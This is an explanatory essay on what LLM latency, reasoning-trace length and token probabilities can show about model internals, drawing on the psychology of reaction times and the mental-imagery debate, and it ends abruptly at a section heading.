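# What response times and token probabilities reveal about the internal processing of language models

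## What is measured, and what it could be evidence of

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Researchers who want to know how a model arrives at an answer often have access to little except its outputs, and they have come to rely on three quantities that accompany them. Latency is the time between sending a prompt and receiving a response. Trace length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that some models generate as reasoning before the final answer. Token probability is the probability a model assigns to a particular next token in a given context.

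All three measures tend to change with an item's difficulty, which is why people find them informative. They also change with the wording of the instructions, the answer format and what the model is told the task is for. These are part of what is usually called task framing, which covers everything about an item's presentation apart from its content. Psychologists had the same problem with human reaction times, most sharply in a dispute over mental imagery. How good the evidence is depends on the claim it has to support, and "this measure reveals the model's internals" can mean at least three different things. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces a token.

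### From prompt to token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. Software first splits the prompt into tokens. English tokens mostly match words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The network then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end of the response.

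One trip through the stack is a forward pass. In a transformer, the network design behind most current large models, each layer adds something to a running vector at each position in the text. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feedforward part transforms what is already in the vector. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question passes through as many layers as an easy one. A model ordinarily does more computation on a question by generating more tokens.

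After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit u and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(u(i)) / [exp(u(1)) + exp(u(2)) + … + exp(u(V))]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5, and the probabilities come out as 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

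The software then either takes the most probable token or, more often, draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before drawing, it often divides every logit by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59. So even the most direct of the three measures can change while the network's computation stays the same, and anyone comparing probabilities across studies needs to know the temperature used in each.

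### Surprisal and the log-odds margin

Researchers rarely report raw probabilities. They often report surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability in context. For "all" it is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; for the less likely "that" it is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up their surprisals, as *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) does for Chinese words. Longer answers tend to have higher totals because they contain more tokens, so answers of different lengths are hard to compare.

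The other summary is the log-odds margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of two candidate answers. For "all" against "the" it is ln 0.44 − ln 0.33, about 0.3. This is also the difference between the two logits, 1.2 − 0.9, because the softmax denominator is the same for both words and cancels.

Because of this cancelling, a new candidate word does not by itself change the margin between two existing ones. Suppose a change of wording brings in a fifth word with a logit of 2.0, while the logits of the original four stay the same. The probability of "all" falls to 0.22 and its surprisal rises to about 1.5, but the margin between "all" and "the" stays at 0.3. Something like this can happen whenever a framing invites new ways of beginning a reply, such as "Well" or "The answer is". A framing can still change the margin if it shifts the logits of the two candidates themselves.

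### Reasoning traces

Since about 2024, developers have trained many models to generate a reasoning trace, a stretch of working that comes before the answer. These are called reasoning models. The training typically rewards the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a simple template required an early version of the model to produce its reasoning before its final answer. The traces grew steadily longer during training, though nobody had set a target for their length.

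A model generates the tokens of a reasoning trace in the same way as any other tokens, and each one becomes part of the context for the next. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on how complex the problem is. The company does not release the raw text, but it reports the number of tokens. Users can choose an effort setting, which makes the same model reason more or less about the same prompt.

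The choice of measure therefore depends partly on access. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the British AI Security Institute's evaluation tool Inspect, lists two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, that reject requests for token probabilities at every effort setting. Outside researchers can measure latency and count tokens for these models, but they cannot obtain surprisals or log-odds margins. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the network, allow all these measurements. The same page shows that default effort differs between models (medium for GPT-6.1 Sol, high for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5), so a comparison of trace lengths "at default settings" compares models at different effort levels.

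### Linking hypotheses

A token count or a logarithm has no psychological meaning without an assumption that connects it to processing, which cognitive scientists call a linking hypothesis. The best-known one involves surprisal. As *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) recounts, the linguist John Hale proposed a monotonic relationship between the probabilities in a sentence-parsing program and the time people take to read each word, with less expected words taking longer. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) points out that the theory concerns an implicit language model in the reader's head, for which researchers substitute a commercial or academic one, and that they still have to specify how surprisal maps onto reading time in milliseconds.

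Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent treatment in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They ask when a resemblance between model and human behaviour justifies treating the model as an explanation of human cognition, and divide the work into four stages. Researchers first adapt the human task to a form the model can process, and then specify the linking hypothesis. Next, they compare the model's results with human data, focusing on conditions where rival theories predict different results. Finally, they repeat the exercise with different models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which features the resemblance depends on.

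Their running example is a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes by working out the pattern. Each shape becomes a set of symbols, and the task is to pick the missing entry. Four different linking hypotheses would each produce a result here:

- Similarity. The researcher looks at the model's internal vectors and asks whether their geometry encodes the pattern in the grid. This requires access to the vectors, and the result can depend on the layer and on how the tokenizer splits words.
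- Surprisal. The researcher checks whether the correct entry has lower surprisal than the wrong ones. Different models give quite different values, larger models do not always predict human reading times better, and small changes of context can move the numbers a good deal.
- Prompting. The researcher gives the model the same instructions as a human participant and records the choice. Nothing internal needs interpreting, but the answer may reflect a habit such as a bias towards "yes".
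- Process traces. The researcher counts the reasoning tokens and treats the count as a counterpart of human response time, expecting harder grids to produce longer traces. The trace, though, may misrepresent what drove the answer, and sometimes the answer is already detectable inside the model before the trace begins.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a strong fit under one of these hypotheses may weaken or vanish under another, so a claim of resemblance always applies to a model together with a linking hypothesis. This position is stricter than the one two of them, Shah and Varma (2025), took a year and a half earlier in *The potential*. They argued that prediction mattered more than explanation and that a model that matched human performance profiles was good enough for predicting human behaviour. The 2026 paper adds the stage of comparing models and holds that behavioural fit alone is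 not enough.

The framework links model outputs to human measurements, but it only partly covers how those outputs relate to what happens inside the model. If traces are longer on just those problems where people slow down, trace length is a useful predictor of human response times. This correlation doesn't show whether the longer traces contain work the model needed to do, or whether the model has learned from human writing to treat hard-looking problems at length.

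### Three meanings of "reveals the internals"

On the weakest interpretation, the causal reading, a measure reveals a model's internals if internal computation causes it. Trace lengths and token probabilities trivially meet this standard, because only forward passes and settings like temperature determine them. (Latency also depends on the hardware and the network connection.) The effects of framing meet it too. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the activations (the values the network computes from that context) but not the weights (the numbers fixed by training). A reworded instruction can alter the output only by altering what happens in the layers, so on the causal reading, a probability that reflects the framing also reflects the internals.

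The stable-property reading is that the measure tracks some property of the model or the item that persists when the framing changes, such as how hard a problem is for the model or which answer the model favours. The numbers need not stay constant. If every trace doubles in length under a new instruction but the problems keep their order from shortest to longest, trace length may still track difficulty. It probably doesn't if their order changes. If the log-odds margin is 0.3 in favour of "yes" under one wording and 0.3 in favour of "no" under an equivalent one, there are no grounds for attributing either opinion to the model.

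*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to choose between the names "Julia" and "Ben" for each word on a list. It often put Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". When asked directly whether women are poor at management, it gave a cautious answer and advised against stereotyping. Ku and colleagues take the word test to reveal an association that the direct question hides. They may be right, but the contrast alone doesn't establish this, because both responses are equally products of the network. A stable association should also appear under other indirect wordings and in other tasks, and the researchers do report that such biases carry over into the models' later decisions.

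The algorithm reading, which is stronger still, is that the measure identifies the procedure a model uses. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished several levels of explanation for information-processing systems. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. For a cash register the problem is arithmetic, which one can learn by seeing that the order of the items never affects the total. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses, which can differ between two cash registers that always give the same totals. The implementation level, below both, concerns the circuits in a cash register, or the weights and artificial neurons in a language model.

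A measure can be highly informative at the computational level and still leave the algorithm unknown. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was 30, but 17% of the time when the correct answer was 29. The researchers had predicted this kind of effect from the training objective. A system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and people write "30" more often than "29". That explanation doesn't specify the algorithm GPT-4 uses to count.

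In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open-weight models add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, with a straight component for its size and circular components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, the models in effect rotate one number by the other, like the hand of a clock. The main evidence came from an intervention on one of the models, GPT-J. They ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the internal vector for that number with the one from the correct sum, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. The vector from the correct sum raised it by 8.34. A nine-component reconstruction of that vector from the helix raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13.

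Researchers can inspect a language model's internals, but they still disagree about which algorithm it uses to add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews rival accounts, including column-by-column addition with carrying and collections of rules of thumb in individual neurons. A correct "85" after "47 + 38 =" is consistent with all of these accounts. Describing the algorithm as the forward pass doesn't settle the dispute. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls that a trivial use of Marr's scheme. That description restates the causal reading, which is true of every answer a model gives and so can't distinguish one procedure from another.

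Behavioural measures can still provide evidence about the algorithm when rival procedures predict different patterns. Ku and colleagues report that models which take images as input easily find a target that differs in a single feature, but do worse as distractors are added if the target is defined by a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares. The models also make more errors when the objects share more features. One would expect these results from a system that processes all the objects at once and mixes up their features, but not from one that inspects them one at a time. Carrying could provide a similar test for addition. A column-by-column procedure needs an extra step for 47 + 38 but not for 41 + 38, while clock-style rotation has no separate carrying step. A smaller log-odds margin on sums with a carry would therefore be evidence for the column-by-column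 procedure. That evidence would be much weaker if the answers to those sums were also rarer in text, because the letter-counting result would then predict the same drop under any algorithm.

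## How psychologists argued from reaction times, and the tacit-knowledge objection

Testing whether sums with a carry take longer applies an old principle in psychology: if a procedure needs an extra step, that step should take extra time. Psychologists have relied on this principle since the 1860s to infer mental procedures from response times, meaning how long people take to answer an item. Most psychologists call these "reaction times". The inference needs a theory that predicts times, and many theories don't. As *place of time in cognition* (2020) notes, a model of how people sort things into categories may not predict how long a judgement takes, because it has no parameter for time.

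### Subtraction, slopes and additive factors

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed the simplest version of the method in 1868, using three tasks. In the easiest, a person makes one fixed response to a signal they expect. In a harder task, several signals can occur and the person responds to only one of them, so they have to tell the signals apart. In the hardest, every signal has its own response, so they also have to choose between responses. Suppose the average times are 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds. Subtracting each time from the next gives 40 milliseconds for telling the signals apart and 50 milliseconds for choosing a response.

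This works only if the extra step leaves everything else unchanged, an assumption known as pure insertion. That assumption may well be false. Someone who knows they will have to choose between responses can't prepare any one of them as fully, so the 50 ms would include the delay from preparing less as well as the time spent choosing.

In 1966 the American psychologist Saul Sternberg got around this by keeping the task the same and varying how much of it there was. Participants memorised between one and six digits, saw a test digit and answered as quickly as possible whether it was one of those they had memorised. The average times lay close to a straight line:

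response time ≈ 397 ms + 38 ms × (number of memorised digits)

With two digits in memory, this comes to 473 ms, and with six, 625 ms. The slope is the extra 152 ms divided by the four extra digits, or 38 ms per digit. The intercept of 397 ms covers whatever doesn't depend on the number of digits, such as seeing the test digit and moving a hand, so Sternberg didn't need a second task to subtract these things.

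Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, at about 26 per second. He also inferred that they go through the whole list even after finding a match, which hardly anyone would have guessed from introspection. If they stopped at the match, they would get through only about half the list before an average "yes", and the line for "yes" answers would be about half as steep as the line for "no" answers. Instead, the two slopes were about the same. But the mathematical psychologist James Townsend and others later showed that the evidence isn't conclusive, because a process that makes all the comparisons at once can produce the same straight line if each comparison slows down when there are more of them.

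Sternberg's additive-factors method, published in 1969, extends this reasoning to two influences at a time. Suppose blurring the test digit adds 60 ms whether people have two digits in memory or six. The effects of blur and list length then add up, which suggests that they act on different stages: blur slows perception of the digit, and a longer list lengthens the search. If blur instead added 30 ms for every memorised digit, the two effects would interact, and blur would probably be slowing the comparisons themselves. The method assumes that each stage finishes before the next begins.

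### Rotating and scanning mental images

In the 1970s psychologists used these methods to study mental imagery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes imagery as an experience that resembles perception but occurs without the appropriate external stimulus. It also warns that people use "mental image" both for this experience and for the picture-like representation in the mind or brain that supposedly causes it. Hardly anyone doubts the experience, but psychologists argued over the picture-like representation, and response times were the main evidence for it.

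The best-known slope in this field comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Eight adults each judged whether the objects in 1,600 pairs of line drawings had the same shape, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different". Every drawing showed an arm-like object built from ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the objects had the same shape but differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so that participants couldn't find the answer by spotting a feature that only one object had. They got 96.8% right.

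For matching pairs, response times rose linearly with the angle, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. These times give slopes of 16.7 to 27.8 ms per degree, or rates of 60 to 36 degrees per second. Shepard and Metzler gave the average rate as roughly 60 degrees per second, which is at the fast end of this range. Response times were no longer for rotations in depth, which change the whole drawing, than for rotations of the drawing on the page. All eight participants reported imagining one object turning until it lined up with the other.

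Shepard and Metzler also tried something close to Donders's subtraction. In some blocks of trials, but not others, participants knew the axis and direction of the rotation in advance. This knowledge shortened response times by no more than 20%, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively attributed the remaining 80% to rotation itself. That is probably too high, because the 1 second that people needed at 0 degrees can't include any rotation, and it makes up about a third of the average time for matching pairs.

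*Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser, 1978) applied the same approach to distance. In the main experiment, 11 students memorised a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, redrawing it until every landmark was within 0.64 cm of its true position. They then pictured the map from memory, focused on one landmark and heard a word. If the word named another landmark, they had to imagine a black speck flying there in a straight line, as fast as it could go while staying visible, and press a button when it arrived. Across the 21 pairs of landmarks, each a different distance apart, the correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

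A rival explanation is that people run through a memorised list of the things between landmarks, without crossing any mental space, and take longer to reach distant landmarks because more things tend to lie in between. Kosslyn and colleagues had tested this with rows of letters. Twelve students pictured a row, started at one end and mentally moved to a letter about 5, 10 or 15 cm away, with zero, one or two other letters on the way. Greater distance and more letters each added time, but the effects didn't interact. By additive-factors logic, covering the distance and inspecting the letters are therefore separate operations. Greater distance also added time when no letters lay in between, which a plain list wouldn't explain.

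They then repeated the map experiment with different instructions. Another 11 students focused on a landmark in their image as before, but they only had to decide as fast as possible whether the second word named something on the map. Nobody told them to scan or consult the image. They answered faster, and the correlation between response time and distance fell to 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as support for their theory, since it indicated that distance matters only when people actually scan an image. If people were instead using a more elaborate list, with empty entries to mark off distance, the list should have slowed this group down too. The researchers concluded that mental images are "quasi-pictorial" and preserve distances as seeing a picture does.

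### Pylyshyn's objection

For the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, the effect of instructions pointed the other way. In *The Imagery Debate* (1981), he argued that the timing results reflected what people know about the world, and that they revealed little about the form in which the mind stores an image. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, restated the case at length. The argument goes roughly as follows:

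1. An experimenter who asks people to imagine an event is asking them to re-create what it would be like to see that event.
2. People know a lot about how events unfold, including how long they take. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it without being able to state it.
3. Participants who do as they are told will therefore make the imagined event last about as long as it should. They know that a speck needs more time to cross a longer stretch of map, so they take longer to press the button.
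4. They would do this whatever form the map took in their minds. It could be a picture, or it could be a description that lists the distances in metres.
5. The times are therefore no evidence for the picture.

Pylyshyn illustrates this tacit-knowledge explanation with the Minute Waltz. If you were asked to imagine a full performance in vivid detail and finished in ten seconds, we would naturally conclude that you hadn't done the task. Taking about a minute is part of what you were asked to do, so the duration can't reveal how the mind works.

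If people imagine events using their beliefs about the world, their mistaken beliefs should affect what they imagine too. Pylyshyn's *Seeing and Visualizing* describes unpublished studies by the psychologist Ian Howard, who dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole at the right moment. People timed the poke as if rings fell at a constant speed and heavier rings fell faster. Real rings accelerate as they fall, and their weight makes no difference. Pylyshyn expects people to imagine the fall according to the same mistaken physics.

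The argument so far shows only that tacit knowledge could produce the results. To test whether it does, Pylyshyn relied on the idea of cognitive architecture, the fixed machinery of the mind, which by definition doesn't change directly when someone learns a fact or adopts a goal. A pattern in people's responses that comes from this machinery should stay the same when their beliefs change, while one that comes from their beliefs should change in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs. Pylyshyn calls a process that changes in this way cognitively penetrable. For example, a participant who slows down after hearing that the imagined path is muddy has shown penetrability, but one who slows down because the room is noisy hasn't.

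Pylyshyn illustrates the distinction with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, but the order is reversed after a certain pattern of long and short pulses. An engineer would not find the reason by studying the wiring, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and their order follows the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same box, with the same wiring, would produce other patterns if it were sending another language. Pylyshyn thinks that most of the core imagery results are likewise regular because of what people are representing.

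He and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning. They showed people a map with a light at each landmark. As each light came on, the previous one went out. The participants then imagined this map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between landmarks. In another experiment, people focused on one landmark and then gave its compass direction from a second one. This should require them to shift attention to the second landmark, but it makes the journey there less prominent. Distance again had no effect on response times.

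One could object that distance didn't slow these participants because nobody had asked them to scan. Pylyshyn replies that this supports his argument, because people can choose how to imagine crossing a map. They can go slowly or quickly, turn back halfway or hop straight to their destination. If the mind stored the map as a picture that attention has to cross, they shouldn't have this freedom. He concludes that the effect of distance is cognitively penetrable and that fixed architecture alone can't explain it.

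### Why the times have to be impenetrable

Pylyshyn's test was part of a more general theory of when a computer program explains human thought, which he set out in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. He calls a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same answers, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. Response times can help establish strong equivalence.

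One program might add by counting up from the larger number, and another by looking up the answer in a table. Both would get 8 + 5 and 8 + 2 right, but only the counting program would need more steps for 8 + 5 than for 8 + 2. If a child's response times rise by a constant amount for each extra unit in the smaller number, this supports the theory that the child is counting.

The child's times support the counting program only if they are a by-product of the computation. The architecture then fixes how long each elementary step takes, so the total time indicates how many steps there were. Suppose instead that the child has memorized the answers, but the teacher has asked to see some counting. The child knows that counting further takes longer and waits accordingly. The times still match those of the counting program, but the child is now producing them on purpose, along with the answer, and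 could do so whatever procedure gave the answer. This is why Pylyshyn accepted matching time profiles as evidence of a shared algorithm only when the times don't change with people's beliefs and goals.

### Demand characteristics and what naive people predict

Experimenters already knew of a related problem, that participants might produce the result they think the experimenter wants. This was plausible because participants are so cooperative. The psychiatrist and psychologist Martin Orne had found that they would add up rows of random numbers for hours, even when told to tear up each sheet after finishing it. In 1962 he gave the name "demand characteristics" to the cues from which participants work out what an experiment is about.

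Imagery experiments seem especially open to this. Margaret Intons-Peterson reported in 1983 that when experimenters expected participants to do better with imagined displays than with visible ones, or the reverse, participants' performance tended to shift accordingly. Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser tried to guard against demand effects by interviewing participants afterwards. Two of the 12 students in their letter experiment had noticed that distance slowed them down. Partly for this reason, the researchers moved to a map with 21 distances, which would make the results harder to fake. No participant in the map experiment said they had suspected the hypothesis.

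These interviews are decent evidence against demand characteristics but almost no evidence against tacit knowledge, because a participant who doesn't know the experiment's purpose can still know that longer journeys take longer. Kosslyn and colleagues also discarded the data of anyone who reported following the imagery instructions less than 75% of the time. This is reasonable for studying imagery, but on Pylyshyn's account it keeps the people who acted out the journey most faithfully.

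Another approach is to describe imagery experiments to people and ask them to predict the results, as Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan did in 1985. People often predicted incorrectly, including for scanning. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002), in *Mental imagery doesn't work like that*, cite this as evidence that participants don't necessarily have the knowledge that Pylyshyn attributes to them. Pylyshyn objects that Denis and Carfantan tested the wrong knowledge, because predicting the outcome of a psychology experiment requires a theory of psychology, whereas his explanation requires only that people have a sense of what it would be like to watch a speck cross a map.

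I think Pylyshyn is right about the questionnaire, but his answer makes the theory harder to test. If people can have the relevant knowledge while failing every question about it, a critic has no obvious way to show that they lack it. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis object that the explanation is empty unless Pylyshyn can find out independently what people tacitly know. Their example is the oblique effect, in which people are worse at making out fine slanted lines than vertical or horizontal ones. The effect also occurs in imagery, but demonstrating it requires a laboratory, so it is hard to see how ordinary people would know about it.

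A 1982 experiment by Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker shows how difficult it can be to settle such cases. Participants judged whether an arrow pointed at a dot that was no longer there, and took longer when the dot had been further away. The participants had predicted this, but not that they would also be slow at the shortest distance, which Finke and Pinker took as evidence against tacit knowledge. Pylyshyn notes that the experimenters hadn't expected this either, and suggests that something else slowed people down at that distance, perhaps crowding of attention. He may be right, but this would explain only the slow responses at the shortest distance, and the general increase in response time with distance may or may not reflect tacit knowledge.

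Comparing imagery with sight doesn't settle the question either. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people's rates of scanning mental images correlate highly with their rates of scanning visible displays, and concluded that the mind represents both in similar ways. But people who reproduce what looking is like would presumably reproduce its speed too.

### An attempt to change the speed of rotation

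Testing the objection requires an experiment that changes people's beliefs and then measures the slope. Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011) did this for rotation in *Mental Rotation is Not Easily Cognitively Penetrable*. They divided 72 volunteers into three groups and gave them objects like Shepard and Metzler's. They told one group to rotate the object on the right until it lined up with the other, and another group to make it jump into position without picturing anything in between. The third group had to compare the objects segment by segment without rotating them. Each group read that its own strategy was the most efficient. Everyone also did an easier task in which they judged whether a tilted letter or digit was normal or mirror-reversed.

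If the straight line came from acting out a rotation, it should have been flat in the groups that had instructions not to rotate. It wasn't:

| Instruction | Slope for 3D objects (ms per degree) | Slope for letters and digits (ms per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Leap | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| Compare segments | 12.8 | 4.2 |

People who were supposed to make the object jump instantly still took about 1.7 seconds longer at 150 degrees than at 0. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for letters and digits. The leap group was somewhat faster on these, and Borst and colleagues estimated the risk of missing a real effect at about 25%.

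The comparison group is also less informative than it looks, because comparing two objects piece by piece may become harder as their orientations diverge, which would produce a slope without any rotation. Eye-tracking work by Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter in 1976 had shown that people look back and forth between the objects to check individual features. The leap group is better evidence because those participants had to achieve the same alignment and had a reason to expect it to take no time.

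The second experiment by Borst and colleagues held the strategy constant and changed only what people believed about speed. Twenty-four new participants first did the rotation task as usual. Then half watched similar objects turning quickly, at 5.5 ms per degree, and half watched them turning slowly, at 22.2 ms per degree. Everyone then repeated the rotation task with instructions to imagine the objects turning at the speed they had just seen.

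The slope went from 10.7 to 11.4 ms per degree in the group that had watched slow rotation, and from 11.2 to 9.8 in the group that had watched fast rotation. Both changes were in the direction of the instructions, but neither was significant, and copying the films would have required the slope to roughly double or halve. The intercept did change. The average time for objects that needed no rotation rose from 1,390 to 1,767 ms in the slow group and fell in the fast group. The participants were evidently trying to comply. They could delay or hurry their response as a whole, but they couldn't much change the time each additional degree took. An experimenter who had looked only at average response times might have concluded that rotation was penetrable.

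With 12 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect on the slope, and Borst and colleagues claim only that rotation is "not easily" penetrable. The result is still a good reason to reject tacit knowledge as a general explanation of imagery results, but it counts less against Pylyshyn's own view than it may seem. In 1981 he said that changes to the instructions and the task could critically influence both scanning and rotation, but by 2002 he considered rotation "probably not cognitively penetrable". He attributed the slope to the limits of working memory, which might force people to turn a shape a little at a time. He had also found in 1979 that the apparent speed of rotation depends on how complex the figure is and how hard the comparison is, which is easier to explain if people work through the figure's parts than if they turn a rigid picture.

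### How much the penetrability test can establish

When new instructions change a time profile in a way that fits people's beliefs, a fixed mechanism can't be the whole explanation. Pylyshyn's 1981 paper claims only that beliefs and goals must explain such effects "at least in part". Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis call penetrability a red herring because nobody denies that knowledge influences imagery. That influence doesn't mean that every property of imagery comes from knowledge. It also doesn't rule out mental pictures, since the mind could store the tacit knowledge itself in a picture-like form.

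New instructions can also replace one procedure with another. Hopping from light to light on an imagined map is different from following a speck across it. The light experiment therefore shows that attending to a distant place in an image needn't take longer, but not what happens when people scan. The architecture may limit how fast they can scan. To find out, researchers would have to keep people scanning and change only their beliefs about how fast they should go, as Borst and colleagues did for rotation. This is also why both sides could cite the correlation of 0.09. Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser read it as the result of leaving out the scanning, while Pylyshyn saw it as another case in which the instructions determined the times.

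A response-time profile that stays the same under new instructions may still reflect what people know rather than their cognitive architecture. Telling people that a belief is false doesn't always remove it. The way people have organised their knowledge can also make response times rise with the number of steps. Roger Shepard and Christine Feng found in 1972 that people who imagine folding a paper shape take longer when it needs more folds. Pylyshyn compares this to naming the fourth letter after M. Most people have to go through N, O and P to reach Q, because they learned the alphabet one letter at a time. Similarly, they know what a single fold does and have to apply that knowledge repeatedly. Telling them to hurry won't let them skip the steps, but the increase in response time doesn't show whether they are folding a mental picture. Pylyshyn therefore treats impenetrability as necessary,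 but not sufficient, for attributing an effect to the architecture.

A time profile also can't identify the form of a representation by itself. The psychologist John Anderson proved in 1978 that for any theory that combines a type of representation with processes that operate on it, there is another theory with a different representation and compensating processes that predicts the same behaviour. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis accept that their scanning results therefore don't require pictures, and turn to the brain for further evidence. Of the 21 brain-imaging studies they knew of, 15 had found activity during imagery in early visual areas, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. In one of their own studies, activity in the first of these areas predicted response times on an imagery task, even after they statistically removed the contribution of the rest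 of the brain. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* similarly concludes that research into the procedures behind human thought has to go together with research into the brain processes that carry them out. But Pylyshyn argued that even if all the findings about the brain were correct, they wouldn't show that people think with pictures.

The penetrability test doesn't depend on how that dispute ends, and it can also be used on language models. A researcher can give a model the same problems with different indications of how long they should take, then check whether its reasoning traces still lengthen by the same amount from one problem to the next.

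## What determines a language model's latency in seconds

A language model's latency depends mostly on how much text it generates and how busy the computers are. This complicates the simplest reaction-time experiment, which is to send a model questions and time its responses. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) lists four different quantities that engineers call "latency". The narrowest is the time a chip spends on a forward pass, and the broadest is the whole wait between a user's request and the response, including network time. The four can differ tenfold for the same model on the same hardware. People outside the company that runs a model can measure only the broadest.

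### The parts of latency

To a good approximation:

latency = network delay + queueing + time to read the prompt + (generated tokens × time per token)

A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, in a phase called prefill. The computation required grows faster than the length of the prompt. According to *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025), a prompt of 32,000 tokens needs four times as much computation as one of 16,000. The chip then has to read the model's weights from memory again for each output token.

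Generated tokens therefore take much longer than prompt tokens. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) timed five small models that accept images and text on a laptop graphics card. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, each prompt token added 0.74 ms and each generated token added 12.46 ms, on top of a fixed 50 ms. Across the five models, a generated token took 11 to 39 times as long as a prompt token.

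Suppose two people ask the same model for 47 + 38. One gets a 20-token reply containing "85", and the other gets 800 tokens of working that end in "85". The network takes 0.05 seconds, reading the prompt takes another 0.05 and each generated token takes 0.01. That leaves the queue. In the simplest queueing model, which Singh and colleagues use as a first approximation, the average wait is

wait = average processing time × u / (1 − u)

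where u is the fraction of the time that the server is busy. If the average request takes 2 seconds to process, people wait 2 seconds when the server is busy half the time and 18 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. The totals are:

| Reply | Server busy 50% of the time | Server busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.3 s | 18.3 s |
| 800 tokens | 10.1 s | 26.1 s |

The short reply from the busy server takes 8 seconds longer than the long reply from the quieter one, even though it has only a fortieth as many tokens. Real servers process many requests together, so the exact waits will differ, but they still rise steeply as a server approaches its capacity. A busy server also generates each token more slowly. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) uses a formula in which the time per token rises with the number of requests processed together, and rises further if their prompts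 are long.

### Generation time and token count

When nobody else is using the computer, latency closely follows the number of generated tokens. Zhan and colleagues used InternVL3-1B to describe photographs on a small computer of the kind used in robots. Over 116 descriptions, the correlation between token count and total time was 0.981.

The model took longer to describe complicated photographs almost entirely because it wrote longer descriptions. It took an average of 13.4 seconds to generate 295 tokens for photographs of three to five objects, and 19.3 seconds to generate 413 tokens for those with 11 or more. The time per token was nearly the same, at 45 and 47 ms. When the researchers instead asked for the main object in one word, the average output fell from 398 tokens to 3, and generation time fell from 18 seconds to 0.07. Reading the prompt and picture still took 1.8 seconds, so the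 total time for the same photographs fell about tenfold.

In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found a nearly linear relationship for two sizes of Qwen3 in simulated medical consultations. The relationship is reliable enough to be a security problem. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes how an eavesdropper can estimate the number of tokens in an encrypted response from its timing. The estimate can reveal the language of the response, because some languages need more tokens than others.

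### Why a hard token takes as long as an easy one

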